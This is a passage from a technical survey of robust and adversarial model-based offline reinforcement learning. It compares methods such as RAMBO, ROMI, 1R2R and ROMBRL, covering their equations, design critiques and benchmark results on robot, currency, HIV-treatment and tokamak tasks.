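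They blame the instability partly on RAMBO's fixed λ. The model gradient also pushes predictions toward regions where the value falls steeply, which produces still larger gradients. RAMBO's loss contains no target for how low the value should go outside the data.

Their replacement, ROMI, supplies a target. For each recorded transition, it takes the true next state $s'$, samples ten states within a distance $\xi$ of it, and finds the one that the critic values least. The model should then predict a next state with about that value:

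$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\Big(\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(\hat s')\big]-\min_{\|\tilde s-s'\|\le\xi}V(\tilde s)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose the recorded next state is worth 10 and the worst state nearby is worth 9. The model's training target is then 9, so predicting a state worth 2 increases the loss. A larger $\xi$ lets the search find worse states, which makes the model more pessimistic. On HalfCheetah medium-expert data, Qiao and colleagues varied $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10. The value estimates fell steadily as $\xi$ grew, and training remained stable.

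If the model were trained only on a value loss, it could predict a completely different state with the right value, and errors would build up over a rollout. ROMI therefore still trains the model by likelihood on the recorded transitions, but a second network learns to weight each transition between 0.5 and 2 so as to reduce the model's value loss. This extra step increases training time by about a quarter compared with RAMBO.

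Unlike RAMBO, ROMI is designed to make the model mildly pessimistic about the recorded transitions and relies on the network to extend that pessimism to unrecorded ones.

The search within distance $\xi$ does not, in general, solve the maximin problem exactly when Wasserstein distance limits the model, although Qiao and colleagues present it as an exact solution. Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Moving a tenth of the probability ten times as far gives the same average distance as moving all of it, but can reach a disastrous state outside the search radius. The true worst case can therefore be worse than the one ROMI finds, though the radius still works as a practical control.

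ROMI scored a total of 953.5 on the twelve robot datasets, compared with 804.1 for RAMBO in the same experiments. It beat RAMBO on eleven datasets and tied on HalfCheetah medium. The largest gain was on Walker2D medium-expert, from 73.7 to 113.3, which suggests that model-based methods need not share RAMBO's weakness on high-quality data. Qiao and colleagues also had more chances to find a good setting for ROMI, since they chose $\xi$ from four values and the rollout length from two, based on performance.

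The ranking was similar on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data from more cautious policies, where ROMI scored 472.2 in total across nine datasets and RAMBO scored 382.8. CQL, which uses no dynamics model, scored 466.3, so ROMI, the repaired adversarial method, beat it by an average of less than one point per dataset.

ARMOR, which Mohak Bhardwaj and colleagues published in 2023, instead trains the adversarial model to minimise the learned policy's advantage over a *reference policy*, such as the controller already in use. The reference policy's advantage over itself is zero in every model, so the best worst-case advantage cannot be negative. An exact solution therefore does at least as well as the reference policy whenever the true dynamics are among the candidate models.

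### The edge of reach

All of these methods treat errors in the dynamics model as the main danger. Sims and colleagues tested that assumption by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. If model errors were the problem, performance should have improved, but the score on Hopper medium data fell from 106.6 to 17.2. On the three Walker2D datasets they tested, scores of between 87 and 116 fell to below 8. HalfCheetah scores fell much less.

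They ran this experiment on MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises model uncertainty, but the result also applies to MOPO and MOReL. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties become zero and the methods all train the same way, without a penalty.

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. Suppose rollouts last five steps and some state lies at least five steps from every recorded state. A rollout can end in that state but can never continue from it. The critic learns through the update

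$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

which uses the value of the next state $s'$ to correct the value of the current one. The state at the edge occurs only as $s'$, so its value influences others but never receives a correction. If it is 50 points too high, then at $\gamma=0.99$ the preceding step inherits an error of 49.5, and further updates carry the error back along the rollout. The policy then heads for the overvalued state.

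They confirmed this in a simple task that involved moving a point on a plane. Training with ten-step rollouts failed even though the model was exact. Training succeeded when they inserted the correct values at the edge states, which made up only 0.4 per cent of the states sampled.

On Walker2D medium-expert data, unpenalised training with a learned model drove value estimates above ten billion. The average reward per step was 3.96 in both the model and the true simulator. Values that high would require rewards of around a hundred million per step, so over-optimistic reward predictions cannot explain them. Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties work on D4RL largely by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where the edge states also lie. They accept that model errors could matter more elsewhere, since learned models of these robots are very accurate.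 Their method, RAVL, trains at least ten critics and uses the lowest estimate, which guards against overvalued edge states even when the model is perfect.

They did not test RAMBO with the true simulator. Their RAMBO scores all come from learned models and match the scores Rigter and colleagues published for a version that starts from a random policy instead of one trained to imitate the data. In their discussion of related work, they state that RAMBO also fails as models improve, but they report no experiment that tests this.

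The test would also be hard to apply to RAMBO. With a fixed, perfect simulator, the adversary would have nothing to train, so RAMBO would necessarily become the unpenalised method. With a trainable model, the adversary steers the model away from any next state to which the critic assigns a high value, even if that value is an overestimate. RAMBO may therefore suppress some edge-of-reach errors, although it was not designed to do so.

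The 2022 results suggest that any protection from the adversarial term is unreliable. In most robot runs, the sum of the critic's average value and its variance was between about 200 and 1,300. On Walker2D medium-expert data with five-step rollouts, it was 6.9 billion without the adversary and 20 million with it. On Walker2D medium-replay data, it was 259 without the adversary and 4.3 million with it. Training clearly became unstable in some runs despite the adversarial term. The sum is not enough to identify the cause, because it combines the size of the value estimates with how much they fluctuate.

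### Whether offline learning needs pessimism

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the usual case for pessimism, which is that an offline learner cannot correct its optimism by trying the actions it overrates. The drawback is that the policy avoids actions the dataset covers poorly, even when they are good.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether that drawback is always worth accepting. They illustrate it with two slot machines. The data contain only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the first machine, even if the second is much better. Their agent instead maximises its average return over many plausible models and remembers what has happened since deployment. It tries the second machine briefly and then settles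 on the better one, so it loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, extends this idea to robots and uses much longer rollouts, typically 64 to 512 steps. Over a rollout of $H$ steps, the estimated return is the sum of the predicted rewards plus $\gamma^H$ times the critic's value for the final state. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma^H$ is 0.95 for five steps, 0.53 for 64 and below 0.01 for 512, so an overvalued final state matters far less in a long rollout. Long rollouts address the weakness that Sims and colleagues found, and versions of NEUBAY with short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation.

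Across 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and achieved the best scores yet on seven of them. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. It still needs a measure of uncertainty, because it ends a rollout when the models in its ensemble disagree too much.

These results weaken the claim that offline learning must plan for the worst case, but experimenting with slot machines does little harm. A robot in a contaminated building could be destroyed the first time it tries an action missing from its data. Averaging over plausible models could still favour caution there, but only if some of those models predict the disaster.

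Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, call their method, PSPO, "pessimism-free" and report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. PSPO samples dynamics models from an ensemble and gives more weight to those whose predictions agree with the critic's current values. The risk is that if the critic overrates an action, models whose predictions support the overestimate gain weight. PSPO drops the penalty on uncertain values but still discourages unfamiliar actions, by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy and allowing each update to change it only slightly.

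## Risk-averse policies and noise at deployment

Researchers use the word *robust* for several aims. A policy can be robust to gaps in its data, meaning that it doesn't rely on actions whose results weren't recorded. It can be robust to bad luck, in an environment where the same action can turn out well or badly. Or it can tolerate disturbances that first appear after deployment, such as a noisier sensor. A policy that is robust in one of these ways may not be robust in the others.

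RAMBO addresses gaps in the data but still maximises average return, so it is indifferent between a guaranteed reward of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Rigter considers maximising the average a natural choice when a policy will run many times, because good and bad luck then average out. The choice is harder in medicine, where an aggressive treatment plan may work best for most patients but badly harm a few. A doctor may reasonably prefer a milder plan with a slightly worse average outcome.

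### Training on the worse outcomes

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, introduced an algorithm for such cases called 1R2R, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2023. It keeps most of RAMBO's training loop but fits the model only once, and then changes which of the model's predictions reach the policy. Each imagined step works as follows:

1. The current policy chooses an action.
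2. The program draws ten candidate next states from the ensemble.
3. The critic estimates the value of each candidate.
4. A risk measure shifts probability toward the candidates with low values. With conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α = 0.5, the five worst candidates get a probability of 0.2 each and the five best get none. At α = 0.9, only the best candidate drops out.
5. The program draws one state from the reweighted list, stores the transition and continues from there. A rollout lasts one or five steps.

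The critic learns from these transitions, so its estimate falls for any action whose candidates differ widely in value.

### One penalty for two kinds of uncertainty

The candidates can differ because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the networks disagree about it (epistemic uncertainty). Rigter and colleagues work out the combined effect in a simple case. Suppose the next state is a single number. Each network predicts a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the centres of these curves are themselves normally distributed around $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and the value changes by $K$ for each unit of the next state. The value of a randomly drawn next state then has variance $K^2(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2)$, and its CVaR is

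$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=V(\mu_0)-|K|\,c_\alpha\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad c_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\frac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right)^2},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α.

At α = 0.1, $c_\alpha$ is about 1.755. With $K=1$, $\sigma_A=0.3$ and $\sigma_E=0.4$, the combined standard deviation is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.88. Enough extra data to remove all disagreement would reduce the penalty to 0.53, which would remain because it comes from chance.

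A one-step example shows both effects. Ordinary model-based training selects an action of 1, which lies outside the data. Among the recorded actions, 0.4 has the best average result, but its results vary. With CVaR at α = 0.1, the best action becomes −0.35, which is well covered by the data and has predictable results.

The formula also gives a standard deviation of 0.5 the same penalty whether it comes from chance or from ignorance, so a user of 1R2R can't penalise one more heavily than the other. Rigter and colleagues suggest risk measures with a separate setting for each.

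More importantly, $\sigma_E$ is the disagreement within the ensemble, and RAMBO was designed to avoid this kind of estimate. The ensemble did matter in practice, because training with a single network became unstable on some D4RL datasets. But increasing its size from five networks to fifteen gave similar or slightly worse results on noisy versions of the Walker2D task.

### Currency, HIV treatment and gusts of wind

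1R2R was competitive with the strongest methods on the standard D4RL robot tasks, which are deterministic. The more relevant tests use stochastic environments and measure the average return over the worst 10% of runs.

In the first, a trader must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and drifts at random toward 1.5, so waiting usually earns more but sometimes earns much less. The data come from a trader who acts at random. 1R2R scored 64.0 on the worst tenth of runs, against RAMBO's 28.7, but its average over all runs was lower, at 78.8 against 99.6. When Rigter and colleagues switched off the reweighting, 1R2R scored 31.4 on the worst tenth and 99.7 overall, almost the same as RAMBO, which is good evidence that the reweighting caused the change. With the reweighting but only one network, it scored 61.3 and 80.1, so most of the caution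 here was a response to chance rather than to missing data.

CODAC, an earlier risk-averse method with no dynamics model, did slightly better than 1R2R on the worst tenth (67.6) and worse on average (74.0). It had probably learned to convert everything immediately, since that policy would give nearly the same scores. A score of 100 stands for 135 units of the new currency, and the starting rate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Converting everything at once would therefore yield 100 units on average, a score of 74.1. Using the factor of 1.755 from the formula above, the worst tenth would average 91.2 units, a score of 67.6. 1R2R took somewhat more risk and achieved a somewhat higher average.

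The HIV task simulates 1,000 days of treatment with two drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. The policy sets a new dose every 20 days, and the reward falls as the virus concentration or the amount of medication rises. 1R2R scored 53.9 on the worst tenth of runs and 73.5 on average, and RAMBO was close behind at 52.5 and 73.3. CODAC scored 26.7 on the worst tenth. So a method that ignores risk, as RAMBO does, can still do well in bad cases if the policy with the best average is also safe.

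For the robot tests, Rigter and colleagues pushed Hopper and Walker2D with a randomly changing force, like wind, at two strengths. They collected new datasets under these conditions, so the policies learned from data that already contained the disturbance. The table averages the worst-tenth scores over the four datasets of each type:

| Dataset type | 1R2R | RAMBO | CODAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
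| Medium | 31.2 | 25.5 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Medium-replay | 42.9 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| Medium-expert | 36.6 | 25.6 | 36.5 | 58.9 |

1R2R did best on medium-replay data and was far behind on medium-expert data. Rigter and colleagues also describe it as the best method on medium data, where it was at or near the top on three of the four datasets. CQL had a higher average on medium data, mainly because it scored 43.1 on Walker2D in strong wind, where 1R2R scored 19.4. Across all twelve datasets, CQL had the highest worst-tenth average of the four methods, although it has neither a dynamics model nor a risk measure.

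1R2R also had a higher overall mean than RAMBO on these robots, about 71 compared with 59, so it did not gain safety by giving up average performance. Reweighting seems to have produced better policies in general, perhaps by keeping them closer to the data.

IQL, which had easily beaten RAMBO in the AntMaze tasks, averaged 94.7 on the standard Hopper medium-replay data, without wind. With moderate wind it averaged −0.5, no better than acting at random. Rigter and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on deterministic benchmarks alone.

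### Risk at each step and risk over a whole run

All these tests measure *static* risk, which concerns the total reward of a run. But 1R2R trains for *dynamic* risk, which applies the risk measure again at every step. Rigter illustrates the difference with a two-step process in which each step has two equally likely outcomes. Of the four possible endings, the two worst have total penalties of 4 and 2. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst half of the runs, which gives 3. Dynamic CVaR counts only the worse outcome at each step, which gives 4.

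Applying CVaR at each step can have a far more extreme effect over a long task than applying it once to the whole run. CVaR at α can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α. For a whole run at α = 0.1, the limit is ten. At α = 0.9 applied step by step, the limit is only 1.11 per step, but it compounds to more than ten after 22 steps. This is why Rigter and colleagues trained with α of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 but evaluated the resulting policies at 0.1. No formula converts a whole-run α into a per-step α, so they chose α and the rollout length for each dataset by trials in the simulator, as they had done for RAMBO.

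They give two reasons for accepting this mismatch. First, caution at every step suits the aim of keeping the policy near its data. Second, static risk would probably require reweighting whole runs, and the model's errors build up over a run.

They also acknowledge that each network is limited to predicting a single bell curve. If a pushed robot either recovers or falls, the curve may be centred on a half-fallen state that rarely occurs. They name more flexible models as the obvious next step.

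### A policy that anticipates its adversary

Chen and colleagues tested disturbances that were absent from the training data. Their algorithm, ROMBRL, shares RAMBO's worst-case goal but treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader (the policy) commits to a move, taking into account the best reply of a follower (the model).

Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the return of a policy with weights $\theta$ in a model with weights $\phi$, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the model's best reply. The leader's gradient is

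$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\phi^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}.$$

RAMBO's alternating updates use only $\partial J/\partial\theta$, which treats the model as fixed. The added product measures how the model would change in response to a new policy and how that change would affect the return. Computing it exactly takes too much computation for large networks, but an approximation kept ROMBRL's training time per epoch within about 13 per cent of RAMBO's.

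During training, ROMBRL also adjusts the balance between lowering the policy's value and fitting the data, to keep the model within a chosen distance ε of the maximum-likelihood model. RAMBO fixes that balance through λ, which Qiao and colleagues found hard to tune.

On Walker2D medium data, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of update. Alternating updates did worst, updates that anticipated the model's response with a fixed balance did slightly better, and those that anticipated it with an adjustable balance did much better. They attribute the gain to anticipating how the constraint will respond.

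A simpler explanation may be that much of the gain comes from the adjustable balance. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, the gradient of a worst case over a fixed set is $\partial J/\partial\theta$ at the worst model, provided that model is unique. Once the model has reached its best reply within the constraint, the added product is zero, so anticipation can help only while the model is still moving towards that reply. The comparison did not include a version with the adjustment but no anticipation, which would show whether this explanation is right.

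### How much noise hurts RAMBO

Chen and colleagues trained policies on the ordinary D4RL data and added noise only when testing them. At each time step, they added random noise to the change in every state variable, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of that change. For example, a joint that would have turned 10 degrees typically ended up within half a degree of that.

Over nine datasets, RAMBO's mean score was 82.7 without noise and 66.0 with it. ROMBRL scored 92.8 and 93.4. But RAMBO's two scores come from different sets of trained policies. The noiseless score is from the public code repository OfflineRL-Kit, and the noisy one is from new runs by Chen and colleagues, who report three random seeds with the results and five in an appendix. The 20 per cent drop therefore includes any difference between the two sets of runs as well as the effect of noise.

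Two datasets account for most of the drop in RAMBO's score. It scored 13.7 on Walker2D medium and 19.5 on Walker2D medium-expert, but averaged 80.1 on the other seven. In 2022, its training on Walker2D medium-expert had already varied widely between seeds without any noise. Failed training runs could therefore explain much of the drop, and testing the same policies without noise would have shown whether they do.

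Other results suggest that 5 per cent noise is a mild disturbance. ROMBRL's score did not fall. When Chen and colleagues doubled the noise on Hopper, RAMBO's score on random data fell from 25.7 to 22.3, and COMBO's score on medium-expert data fell from 110.1 to 108.1.

Stronger noise required more caution in training. On Hopper medium-replay data, a small ε was enough at 5 per cent noise, but 20 per cent noise called for a much larger one. A set of models built to cover missing data protects against a later disturbance only if it is wide enough to include a similar one, so the designer needs some idea of which disturbances to expect.

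Chen and colleagues also tried a less familiar problem, the control of a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. A set of neural networks trained on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, stood in for the real machine. The policy adjusted the heating power, the torque and the magnetic field to make the plasma's pressure, density or rotation follow a target. Lower tracking errors are better:

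| Target | ROMBRL | CQL | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised pressure | 70.9 | 78.4 | 121.1 |
| Density | 60.0 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| Rotation | 10.6 | 39.2 | 300.3 |

RAMBO's rotation error had a standard deviation of 260.5 between seeds, so its poor average reflects erratic training as well as poor control. Chen and colleagues did not tune any method for these tasks. They used each method's settings for Walker2D medium-expert because the data are of similar quality. This choice was unlucky for RAMBO, since that dataset is one of those on which its training is least stable. The test still shows how badly RAMBO can fail with borrowed settings, which a user who cannot run trials has to rely on.

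### Other adversarial and robust models

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation*, object that RAMBO adds computation without becoming easier to apply to new tasks. Their method, MORAL, resembles 1R2R. MORAL draws candidate next states from an ensemble, and an opponent picks one of the lowest-ranked. This process replaces fixed-length rollouts, whose length users have to set for each dataset. MORAL averaged 86.3 over 15 D4RL tasks.

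*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) targets the static risk that 1R2R leaves aside. It uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise in stages into a complete run instead of predicting one step at a time. At each stage, the algorithm nudges the run toward a lower total reward, so the policy trains on bad runs and not just bad steps. Generating the run as a whole also reduces the build-up of errors that had discouraged Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes from taking this approach. The resulting policies performed better than those of earlier methods when the simulator's physics changed. But the algorithm keeps collecting new data as it learns, so these results do not carry over directly to a fixed dataset.

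Other methods train policies on a *curriculum* of environments chosen to be difficult but solvable. They usually need a simulator with adjustable settings. *Robust Offline Learning via Adversarial World Models* applies the idea offline by using a model learned from recorded data.

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, use a curriculum to decide which data to collect. Their agent explores many variants of an environment before it is given a task, and learns one model of them all from camera images. It later learns each task entirely inside that model. They prove that the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible policy, over all variants and tasks, is at most a constant times the model's largest expected error in any variant. Their algorithm, WAKER, therefore collects more data from variants where it estimates the error is largest,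 based on disagreement within an ensemble. One time in five it picks a variant at random, so that none is neglected.

They tested the policies on 100 random variants and averaged the ten worst results. In a task of sorting coloured blocks, WAKER scored 0.71, compared with 0.40 for choosing variants at random. The gains were smaller on most of the walking and hopping tasks. Collecting data only in the most complex variant lowered the sorting score to 0.24, because the model had then learned too little about the others.
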